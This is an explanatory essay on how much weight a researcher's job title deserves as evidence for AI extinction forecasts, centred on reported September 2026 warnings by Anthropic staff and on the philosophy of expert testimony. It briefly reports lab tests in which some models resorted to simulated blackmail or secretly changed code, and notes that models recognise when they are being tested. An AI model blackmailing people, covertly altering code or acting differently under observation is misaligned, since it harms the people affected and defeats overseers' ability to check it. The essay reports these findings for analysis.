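# Deference to AI lab researchers on AI risk: whether a job title is evidence for a prediction

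## The warnings of September 2026 and the question they raise

Deference to AI researchers on AI risk means adopting a researcher's view of how dangerous AI is, or moving towards it, because the researcher holds it and not because of the reasons behind it. The subject mostly concerns staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which people in the field call labs. Some lab employees think the technology could kill every human being, and have said so publicly. A listener who cannot settle the technical questions alone has to decide how strongly the speaker's job counts as evidence. Philosophers have long asked how far to trust the word of someone better placed to know, and on two days in September 2026 a very large number of people had reason to ask this about AI.

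### What the three researchers wrote

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, most of it at OpenAI. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for about four months and left before any of his shares there vested. Pretraining is the first large stage in making a language model. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Much of the model's general ability comes from this stage. Pretraining researchers look for ways to make models more capable, which is a different speciality from studying how a capable model might go wrong.

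Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outthink the most capable humans. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that many executives and senior researchers speak soberly to the press but admit their fear in private. Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million views in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

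Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior and better credentialed people had given some version of this warning. This time, colleagues who still worked at the company publicly agreed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night. (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the date as Wednesday 9 September, which it already was in London.) He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He credited Anthropic with doing what it could, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on the way to one. In a further passage, which TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could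 Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. He wrote that this process was moving faster than Anthropic had expected.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and alignment science is research on how to do this. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that researchers at Anthropic build automated tools to search models for deception and similar failures, and test in staged situations whether models will do harm to reach a goal. Some models in these experiments resorted to simulated blackmail or secretly changed code. A person who runs such a programme learns early which failures occur and which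 remedies work.

The third statement came from Samuel Marks. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* gives his position as scalable-oversight lead, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. According to Marks, developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour but "nothing that can robustly align them".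 To the extent that they have a plan, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

Neither man spoke for the company. Marks said so at the start, and Hubinger qualified his number with "personally." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* rightly stresses that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

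### Three kinds of claim

A statement serves as testimony when a listener treats it as a reason to believe what it says. Most of what anyone knows about the inside of a company comes from testimony. How reliable it is depends on how the speaker could find out, which can vary from one sentence to the next. If a nurse says that her ward has no free beds, listeners have little reason to doubt her. If she adds that the hospital will close within ten years, her job gives her some evidence, since she sees the empty posts and the broken lifts, but the closure depends on budgets and elections that she follows about as well as her patients do.

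The posts of 8 and 9 September mix claims of this sort, and a listener who accepts or rejects them as a block will go wrong somewhere. They fall into three kinds:

- A *belief report* tells what the speaker's colleagues think. Coxon's sentence about people who "earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone is one.
- A *work report* tells how the work stands. Hubinger's "we do not yet have a plan" is one.
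- A *forecast* tells what will happen in the world, or how probable it is. Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" is one.

Coxon's job strongly supports the belief report. He worked among the people whose opinions he described and heard what they admit when no journalist is present. According to a profile in The Bhutanese, he discussed his decision to leave with "many" colleagues beforehand and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. An outsider could not easily have learned this. Hubinger and Marks, who were both better placed to know than Coxon was after four months, then confirmed it.

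This report of what AI developers believe warrants some caution. "The people building AI" is a vague phrase, and Coxon himself wrote in the same thread that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People may hold a belief without taking it to heart, but his remark does suggest that the conviction is less uniform than his broader claim implies. Marks generalised about seniority across several companies without offering a count. The three statements are also not independent, since they came from one company in one evening, and two were replies to the other. The open letter of July 2026, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, fits Marks's claim that many staff want to slow down. But in the text CBS News quotes, the signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, and a person can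 want those tools without expecting extinction. These limits don't make the report doubtful in substance, and it can be checked by asking more people.

The work report is equally credible, though it depends more on Hubinger than on Coxon. If Anthropic had a plan for aligning a superintelligence, the head of alignment science would be among the first to know about it and would probably have helped write it. Marks, from a neighbouring team, described the same lack of a plan in other words. Coxon could report what anyone who works with the models would notice. He told Axios, for instance, that models now recognise when they are being tested, and that this has become a daily part of working with them. His broader accusation of irresponsibility is harder to classify. In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried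 about what pressure would do later. Part of what sounds like a work report in his thread is therefore a forecast about how companies will behave.

Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan also combines a fact, that no plan existed in September 2026, with a judgement, that the company was "not clearly on track" to one. The judgement compares present progress with an amount of future work that nobody has measured. A lead researcher's judgement is still worth a good deal here because he knows how fast his own field advances, but it depends partly on things he cannot look up.

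Hubinger's job lends much less support to the forecast. For AI to kill all humans by September 2036, recursive self-improvement must produce a superintelligence in that time, and alignment must still be unsolved, or solved but not applied. The system must then act against people, find the physical means to kill all of them, and meet no effective resistance from governments, companies or anyone else. Hubinger has inside knowledge of the early steps, but the later ones concern factories, armies, public institutions and the behaviour of frightened people, and many of those who disagree with him dispute these later steps. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes optimists who argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, and that societies usually notice a danger and correct for it. They may be wrong,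 but a career in alignment science does not obviously equip a person to show that, and Hubinger's post did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

Axios, in its report on the three researchers, argued that it would be reckless not to take lab staff seriously, because they see models that the public has not seen. This is a fair reason to listen to them, but it gives less support for accepting the number, since Hubinger himself called the risk from present models low. He fears a system that does not exist yet, at Anthropic or anywhere else, so he cannot observe it through his access to this year's unreleased models. That access does let him see how fast capabilities are growing, and his report of what he sees is valuable. But to get from that growth to extinction he has to make an inference, as would an outsider with the same facts.

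This is also why Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" confirmed less than it seemed to. The next words are "we really do earnestly believe", so he was vouching for the report of what staff believe. The blogger paddo (2026) argued in *I Agree With Jacob* that the alignment lead's endorsement, with a number attached, turned one man's resignation into a disclosure. The endorsement did disclose what the staff think and the lack of a plan, but it could not disclose the extinction risk, because a person can disclose only what he has found out. The same post later concedes that the 10% is a belief and not a measurement. Marks's text shows how easily these kinds of claim can be confused. His sentence "This could happen in the next few years" comes straight after one about what developers believe, and a reader cannot tell whether he is still describing their opinion or giving his own.

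### What exactly the forecast claims

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Doom" has no agreed meaning, and quoted figures often refer to different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, has given 10% to 20% for AI causing human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

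Hubinger's version is narrower than these. It concerns the death of all humans within ten years, and it gives only a lower bound. He said "more than 10%", so his estimate could be 11% or 60%. Coxon gave a much earlier date, "by the end of the decade", or about 2030, but said only that it "could" happen, which implies only that the probability is above zero. Newspapers soon blended the two claims. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article attaches the 10% to "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's ten years to roughly four, so anyone who defers to that version is deferring to a forecast he did not make.

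Axios adds that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as though Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why the warning shocked people, but the two cases differ in the evidence available. An aircraft engineer who gave such a number would have test flights, component failures and decades of accident reports to draw on. Hubinger's title and seriousness resemble the engineer's, but there is no record of past superintelligences to give such a number the same authority.

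The number can still be evidence. A sincere forecast at least shows what the forecaster believes, so a listener who had assumed that the people closest to the technology were calm about it learns that at least one of them is not. Whether that should change the listener's view of the danger depends partly on the listener's prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing new evidence. Suppose a reader's prior for AI killing all humans by September 2036 is 1%. She reads ">10% within the next decade" on an anonymous account, with no argument attached, and her estimate barely changes. Then she learns that the account belongs to the man who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The forecast is the same and she has heard no new argument for it, so any further change in her estimate is deference to the speaker. The question is how much more a listener should believe the forecast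 because of who made it, and whether her estimate should therefore stay the same, move by a fraction of a percentage point, or move all the way to his figure.

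## What it takes for a job title to be evidence

A job title is evidence for a claim only if people with that title are more likely to assert the claim when it is true than when it is false. Seniority, fame and sincerity matter only if they affect that difference. Suppose a bank's chief economist predicts a crash every January, whatever the state of the market. She may be eminent and believe every word, but her prediction this January is no reason to sell. A junior technician who reports gas leaks when they occur, and rarely otherwise, gives much better evidence than the economist does.

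### Bayes' rule and an invented example

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability that a person would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the person would make it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

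Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the listener's odds before she hears the statement, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the same rule to expert opinion, treating an expert's belief in a claim as the evidence and the likelihood ratio as its weight.

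The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives a prior of 20% to the claim "the evidence inside the labs supports a risk of at least 10%", where the risk is that AI kills all humans within a decade. She thinks an alignment lead would assert this claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. When an alignment lead asserts it, her odds go from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If she had heard it from a random member of the public, who would assert it with probability 0.20 if it is true and 0.18 if it is false, the ratio would have been about 1.1 and her posterior 22%, so the title accounts for the difference between 22% and 33%.

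The public's two numbers are close together because most people cannot see the evidence inside the labs, so it hardly affects what they say. The alignment lead does see it, but his second number is still well above zero because he could say the same thing if he were gloomy by temperament, or if labs tended to hire people who were already worried. If the reader decided that an alignment lead would say it with probability 0.6 whether or not the claim is true, she would have to stay at 20%. This would not show that the claim is false. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) illustrates the point with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An observer sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

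On the same invented numbers, the reader should lower her estimate if an alignment lead is asked about the claim and does not affirm it. The chance of the lead not affirming it would be 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false, so the reader's probability should fall from 20% to 12.5%. If she raises her estimate whenever a lab researcher is alarmed but dismisses every calm one as loyal to the company, she needs a reason to think that the calm ones would sound calm whatever they had seen.

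### Believing the claim and adopting the number

At 33% the reader still thinks the claim more likely false than true. She is also a long way from giving extinction a probability of 10%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she would put the risk at 10% if the claim about the labs' evidence were true and at 1% if it were false. Her overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how probable she finds each case. It was 2.8% before she heard anything, and it becomes 4% after the alignment lead speaks. After the member of the public speaks it is just under 3%. The title has moved her estimate of the danger by about one percentage point. (A reader whose overall estimate starts at 1% could not have given the claim a prior of 20% on these terms, because a fifth of 10% already comes to 2%.)

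A listener who fully accepts the claim still does not have to adopt the speaker's number, because she may know things about governments or factories that the evidence inside the labs leaves out. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2008) surveys Bayesian research in which the listener treats an expert's stated probability as evidence, like the result of an experiment. She estimates how likely this expert would be to state that number in each possible state of the world, though she may well not know what the expert has observed. This research usually assumes that experts are honest. The survey also covers a separate literature in game theory on experts who slant their messages because they care what the listener does. A listener who suspects slanting can allow for it when she estimates those probabilities.

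*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) gives a close parallel from forensic science. A fingerprint examiner named Bert reports his likelihood ratio for whether two prints come from the same source. Alice, who has to interpret his report, works out how likely Bert would be to report such a value if the prints came from the same source and if they did not, rather than adopting his ratio as her own. If she has never seen the values that he or any other examiner has produced, she is very unsure of both probabilities, and his report affects her less. It would affect her more if he also supplied results from test cases in which a third party knew the answer. A reader of Hubinger's post is like Alice without any past results, because she knows the number and the title but there are no test cases to go with them.

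### What a title stands in for

In practice, a listener seldom knows the two likelihoods, but a job title helps her guess them because it is a visible proxy for facts she cannot see. These include training, which makes a person better at interpreting evidence, and access to evidence that outsiders lack. A title also implies that informed colleagues chose the holder over other candidates. It may carry responsibility for a question, so that the holder has had to think about it and others will tell him if he gets it wrong. Each of these can widen the gap between what a person would say if a claim were true and what he would say if it were false, but only for claims to which the training or access is relevant.

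Goldman counts credentials, including work experience, as a form of agreement among experts. Established people in a field certify a newcomer once he has mastered what they consider its fundamental methods and basic facts, so a credential can be no better than their standards. When a company makes someone head of a research team, it vouches for his research and perhaps his management. If the whole field shares a mistaken assumption, the people who make the appointment are unlikely to notice it in the candidate.

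"Member of technical staff" is the least informative of the titles in the September coverage. The news site Zeteo collected statements from people who had issued warnings after Coxon's resignation, and listed four of them as "Technical Staff", two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. It added "Safety Oversight" for one of the OpenAI employees and gave no speciality for the other three. A reader can infer from the title that an AI company hired the person for technical work and that he probably sees more of its models than she does, but not whether he trains models, maintains the computers or studies deception, or how long he has worked there. "Research scientist", the title Zeteo gives for a Google DeepMind employee on the same list, at least names the kind of work. With either title, the words that follow it, such as "Safety Oversight", are usually more useful.

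An "alignment science lead" has a definite field and responsibility, so the title counts for a lot when its holder describes the state of alignment research. But reports differ on Hubinger's title. CBS News calls him "Alignment Science Lead", whereas the journalist Ali (2026) calls him "Head of Alignment Stress-Testing". The second title suggests a narrower job, looking for faults in Anthropic's safety methods. Someone in that job would know more about faults than most people, which would raise the likelihood ratio of his risk estimate, but he would also be more likely to have faults on his mind when making it, which would lower the ratio.

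A chief scientist has a wider view, across all of a company's research, and is appointed mainly for scientific standing. CBS News quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing earlier in September 2026 that the present time "calls for extreme caution" and that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI is. If the chief scientist of a leading lab finds its models hard to measure, outsiders have good reason to believe it. But access depends on the employer as well as the post. Geoffrey Irving, who is also on Zeteo's list, is chief scientist of the organisation Resolution and formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He has the same title as Pachocki, but it does not show that he can see what OpenAI is training now.

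The chief executive sees the most of the company, including its finances, its dealings with governments and its plans for the next model. Boards and investors choose some chief executives for their ability to run a business, and others hold the title because they founded the company, so it is weak evidence of scientific training. Some, like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were researchers first, but a listener learns that from their biographies, not their title. Chief executives also speak for the company almost whenever they speak in public, which makes it harder to tell whether an estimate is what they believe or the company's position.

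Which of these titles deserves the most weight therefore depends on the question. An ordinary member of technical staff who worked on last month's training run is a better source than the chief executive on whether it went better than expected, but the chief executive is a much better source on whether the company would delay a product while a rival pressed ahead. People with any of the four titles have some access to information relevant to a forecast of human extinction, but none of their jobs includes getting such forecasts right.

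### Why laypeople rely on experts at all

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued influentially that this kind of reliance is often rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, though he didn't have the evidence for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but life was too short to do it for all of them. Hardwig concluded that a layperson's belief in a claim is rational if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could not carry out the inquiry behind it, judge the result or perhaps even understand it. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, because a growing share of their beliefs would depend on inquiries they had not made.

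Hardwig went further and concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because a layperson who insists on working everything out herself will end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than the experts could have given her. Experts have to rely on one another in the same way. His example was a particle-physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in it. Hubinger presumably relies on the people who train Anthropic's models, so some of what he passes on is itself their testimony.

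Hardwig's conclusion has limits, and several of them apply to the extinction forecast. He confined it to claims for which evidence exists, and he expected experts to be less often mistaken only where long inquiry is an effective way to find the answer. Long inquiry can show whether a model deceives its testers, but nobody has established how much it helps in predicting whether humanity will survive until 2036. Hardwig also let the layperson refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is giving in to peer pressure. He granted that when the best experts disagree, the layperson has no rational method for choosing a side and should suspend judgement if she can. Experts do disagree about AI and extinction, so even Hardwig's demanding view does not require a reader to accept Hubinger's figure. The arithmetic of odds is more helpful here than his choice between believing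 and abstaining, because it lets the reader move part of the way towards that figure.

Hardwig also denied that the layperson's reasons are evidence for the claim itself, which conflicts with the likelihood-ratio account. On his view they show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, because the case for a proposition gets no stronger when a layperson learns that someone has evidence for it. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) disputes this and argues that one can reject Hardwig's thesis and still accept that people depend on experts. That seems right. If an expert is likelier to assert something when it is true, his assertion is evidence for anyone who hears it, even though it adds nothing to the expert's own evidence. Hardwig was more convincing when he said that a chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who has the evidence.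 If a thousand newspaper readers believe in a 10% risk because Hubinger does, they still count as only one source.

### Goldman's five sources

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. Goldman replied that she may lack the expert's reasons and yet have reasons of her own for thinking that his are good, or better than a rival's. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in their field that she would rely on to decide between them. In the present case, the rival could be a researcher who puts the risk of extinction far below 1%. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that the novice might use:

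- *The experts' arguments.* A novice often cannot check the premises, but she can notice whether one expert keeps answering objections that the other leaves standing. Hubinger's post answered no objections, so it gives her little to compare with a rival's case.
- *Agreement from other experts.* An additional voice counts only so far as its owner was likelier to agree if the claim was true than if it was false. Marks and Coxon share Hubinger's alarm, but all three have worked at the same company, so they add less than strangers would.
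- *Appraisals of the expert by others, including credentials.* Anthropic's decision to put Hubinger in charge of alignment science speaks well of his research, and leaves open how good he is at forecasting.
- *Interests and biases.* Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the cancer-drug studies that nonprofit organisations had sponsored and in 5% of those that drug companies had sponsored. Hubinger's warning goes against his employer's obvious commercial interest, though money is not the only thing that can bias an estimate.
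- *Track record.* Hubinger's forecast has a deadline in 2036, so any record that could support it now has to come from his predictions about other things.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five, and his reason explains how a novice can judge an expert at all. In 2001, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep turning out right, laypeople can conclude that he knows something they don't, even if they never learn how he makes them. They can then extend some trust to the people he trains or recommends. A novice who consults credentials or asks other experts is still relying on experts, as Hardwig had pointed out. Her trust in them must eventually rest on results that she or another layperson could see.

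### Sound and fallacious appeals to authority

Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Walton, who studied everyday argument, held that many such appeals are reasonable but defeasible, which means that they support a conclusion until further information defeats them. In its basic form, the argument runs as follows. A source is an expert in a certain subject, the source asserts something that belongs to that subject, and therefore the assertion is plausibly true. Walton attached six critical questions to it:

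1. How credible is the source as an expert?
2. Is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
3. What did the source actually assert that implies the claim?
4. Is the source personally trustworthy?
5. Does the claim fit with what other experts assert?
6. Does the source's assertion rest on evidence?

An appeal to authority becomes fallacious when the person making it tries to stop others from asking such questions. Walton observed that this is easy to do, because the halo effect of authority leads listeners to give expert opinions too much credit, and anyone without credentials who raises a doubt can look presumptuous. "The man who runs alignment at Anthropic says we have a one-in-ten chance of dying, and who are you to argue?" is a fallacious use of Hubinger's title. A sound use would be "He leads alignment science at Anthropic and says that the company has no plan for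 aligning a superintelligence. He would know if it had one, so it probably doesn't."

Both speakers rely on Hubinger and the same post, and both could give a good answer to the question about his credibility. Their answers differ mainly on the second and third questions. On the second, the existence of a plan at Anthropic is clearly within Hubinger's field, while extinction is only partly within it. On the third, a person who tells a friend that "Anthropic has found a 10% risk" misreports Hubinger, who gave only a personal estimate.

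A more radical objection is that critical questions like these cannot fix a form of argument that is weak to begin with. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. Walton replied that Mizrahi had reduced the argument to "an expert says it, therefore it is true" and left out the premises that the critical questions test. This answers only part of the objection, because the questions help only if they identify experts who do better than novices.

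For Mizrahi to be right about titles, alignment leads would have to be no better than novices at telling true claims about extinction from false ones. Their likelihood ratio would then be about 1.1, the same as the public's, and the title would add no evidence. An expert's claim can be evidence even if experts are usually wrong. In the invented example, the alignment lead's claim still has a two-thirds chance of being false after he makes it, but it raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 33%. Whether alignment leads do better than novices is a factual question about forecasting, and neither a definition of expertise nor a list of questions can settle it.

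A listener can put Walton's sixth question to Hubinger directly, and part of his answer is already public. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes him using the words "as we have said" in a remark about the pace of recursive self-improvement. Those words refer to earlier statements by the company. The listener can look those statements up and test them against what else she knows about the speed of AI research, so that she weighs a reason as well as a job title.

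## Whether arguments make the speaker's authority irrelevant

A listener who can see for herself why a claim is true has little use for the speaker's title. The best-known case for this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Yudkowsky writes about AI and rationality and has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, though the essay takes its examples from geology and physics. One fact screens off another when a person who knows the first learns nothing more from the second. Yudkowsky held that a good argument screens off the authority of the person who makes it.

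### The geologist, the delinquent and the sprinkler

Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Neither gives a reason. Arthur assigns a 90% probability to Barry's claim and 10% to Charles's. He then hears two surprising claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Arthur again assigns 90% and 10%. So far, a strong authority and a strong argument seem to affect Arthur's beliefs equally.

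Arthur then learns more about both pairs. Barry and Charles each present a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good, with references that check out. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns. Yudkowsky argued that Arthur should still find David far more believable than Ernie, but that Barry now has at best a minor advantage over Charles.

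He explained this with a causal chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who notice them come to believe it. The chain therefore runs from the truth, through the quality of the arguments, to the expert's belief. The belief is a sign of the truth only because it is a sign that good arguments exist, and a person who has examined the arguments doesn't need the sign. In symbols:

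P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky compared this to a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night should not change her answer.

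An invented example shows the same pattern for an expert. A reader initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. The chance that a good argument for it exists is 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The chance that the expert believes the claim is 90% if the argument is good and 30% if it is bad.

| What the reader knows | Her probability for the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
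| The expert believes it | 32% |
| The argument is good | 50% |
| The argument is good and the expert believes it | 50% |
| The argument is bad and the expert believes it | 6% |

Learning what the expert believes raises a reader's estimate by twelve percentage points, to 32%, if she knows nothing else. Her estimate then moves up to 50% or down to 6% when she learns how good the argument is. If she already knows how good the argument is, learning what the expert believes doesn't change her estimate.

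Yudkowsky attached two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, since otherwise they are "just impressive noises". The speaker must also have given his best argument, including every step and every authority he himself relied on. Even then, Yudkowsky granted, authority still carries some weight. A leading expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself on probability theory if the two of them made exactly the same statement. But he also held that "algebra trumps authority", and he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

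### When the listener cannot check the argument

Few people who read Hubinger's post could assess a technical case about the alignment of superintelligence, so they do not meet Yudkowsky's first condition. The calculation above takes for granted that the reader knows whether the argument is good. Suppose instead that she judges arguments correctly only 75% of the time. If this one looks good to her, she should go from 20% to 32%, and if she then learns that the expert believes the claim, to 42%. His authority is worth ten points to her because he may have caught a mistake that she missed. (This assumes that the two of them make unrelated mistakes. If the argument has a hidden flaw that would fool them both, his agreement is worth less.)

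So the objection makes screening off a matter of degree, roughly as Yudkowsky's own qualification does. It is also stronger for some steps of an argument than for others. A layperson probably can't tell whether a given training method will produce a deceptive model. She most needs an alignment researcher's authority on technical steps like this one, which is also where he has the most. She is better able to consider whether a machine could run power stations without human help, or whether governments would notice a danger in time. She can also watch for objections that one side never answers, as Goldman suggested.

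A harder problem is that an expert may not publish all his reasons. Yudkowsky's chain has one place for "the argument", but there are two arguments, the one that convinced the expert and the one he published. Only the first could screen off his belief completely. A lab researcher may have seen results that his contract forbids him to discuss, or have watched models fail in hundreds of small ways that he could never write down. If he knew a practical way for an AI to kill everyone, he would have good reason not to publish it. Anyone who weighed only his public case would then be ignoring evidence that influenced him.

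This leaves the researcher some authority after he has given his reasons, but how much depends on what the hidden evidence could be about. Confidential test results can show that a model is more capable or less obedient than the public thinks, but they can hardly show how armies would respond to an AI in 2033. Anybody can also claim to have evidence he may not share, and the claim should carry weight only if the people who make it usually do have such evidence. Hubinger didn't make this claim in his post. A researcher with confidential evidence could at least say what kind it is, or show it to outsiders who agree to keep it secret.

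A reader can also understand an argument and be convinced by it even though it is false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) described a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job applicants with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion when the argument for it was valid. Alexander defended people who lack this skill. He had read books that rewrote ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was right, and that he did better to side with the established scholars.

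If a false argument would convince a reader as easily as a true one, her being convinced has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it is little or no evidence that the argument is true. Yudkowsky's formula still holds, because it concerns how good the argument is rather than how convincing it seems, but she can't use it. Alexander's rule also has a drawback, because a person who never acts on unusual arguments will ignore the correct ones too. He therefore kept it for fields he knew little about, where misleading arguments are common.

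Extinction from AI looks like such a field to most readers. Many find the case for expecting it persuasive, then read a sceptic and find him persuasive too. But Alexander's remedy depends on established scholars agreeing, as historians do about most of the ancient world. AI researchers do not agree about extinction, so a reader who distrusts her own judgement here has no settled expert opinion to defer to.

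### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with her own reasons once an authority has spoken. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed one answer for commands. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect him to consider the reasons on both sides. Once he has decided, they are supposed to act on his decision instead of those reasons, which would otherwise be counted twice. Raz called such a decision preemptive.

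Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) summarises her Preemption Thesis as the claim that a person who realises that an authority believes something should adopt the belief and let it replace all her earlier reasons on the matter. The main argument for this concerns reliability. Suppose a doctor is right about a certain type of rash 90% of the time, a patient who reads about it online is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right in about six cases out of seven. A patient who overrules the doctor whenever her own reasons feel strong will mostly make herself less accurate.

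The rival position is the total-evidence view, on which the layperson weighs the authority's belief as one more reason alongside the rest. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who treats experts as advisers in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). Her main objection to preemption concerns outrageous claims. If a trusted authority says something monstrous or absurd, a listener should be able to conclude that he is wrong, but to do so she would have to rely on her existing beliefs, which preemption requires her to set aside. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (Lackey 2021) extends the objection to experts who exploit the people who trust them.

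*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against the first of these objections. It concedes that, under preemption, a layperson cannot reject an expert's judgement merely because it is outrageous, but counts this in the view's favour because some outrageous expert judgements are true. She may still reject a judgement if she has evidence that undercuts the expert's reliability, as the red lamp undercut the observer's eyesight in Pollock's example. This seems right about the warnings of September 2026. "AI could kill all humans" sounds outrageous to many people, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it, since several true statements about nuclear weapons would have sounded just as outrageous in 1935.

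Bayes' rule can accommodate both sides. It is formally a total-evidence view, because everything the listener knows goes into her estimate. But if the doctor knows everything the patient has read and interprets it better than she can, his opinion screens off her reasons. They add nothing once she knows what he thinks, so she should adopt his opinion. A good argument can screen off authority in the same way. Whether a listener's own reasons should change her estimate depends on whether the expert has already taken into account what she knows, and whether he interpreted it well.

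When Hubinger reports that no plan exists for aligning a superintelligence, he has almost certainly taken account of any evidence an outsider has. An outsider who had inferred from Anthropic's published research that there must be a plan should drop that inference. His forecast is much less likely to take account of everything a civil servant knows about emergency planning or an engineer knows about electricity grids, and they have no reason to discard that knowledge when they hear it. They also couldn't simply replace their own estimate with his, as preemption requires, because "more than 10%" is not a single probability.

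*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* raises a different difficulty, about people who already agree with the authority. Someone who has thought carefully about AI and come to fear it would have to replace her reasons with the fact that Hubinger is worried. She would then understand the subject less well than before, and if he changed his mind she would have no reason left for her view. The article proposes a "Socratic" alternative, in which the authority's view prompts her to reconsider how her own reasons fit together. This suits the present case, where a reader may have to revise her opinion again in a few months.

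### Modesty and cascades

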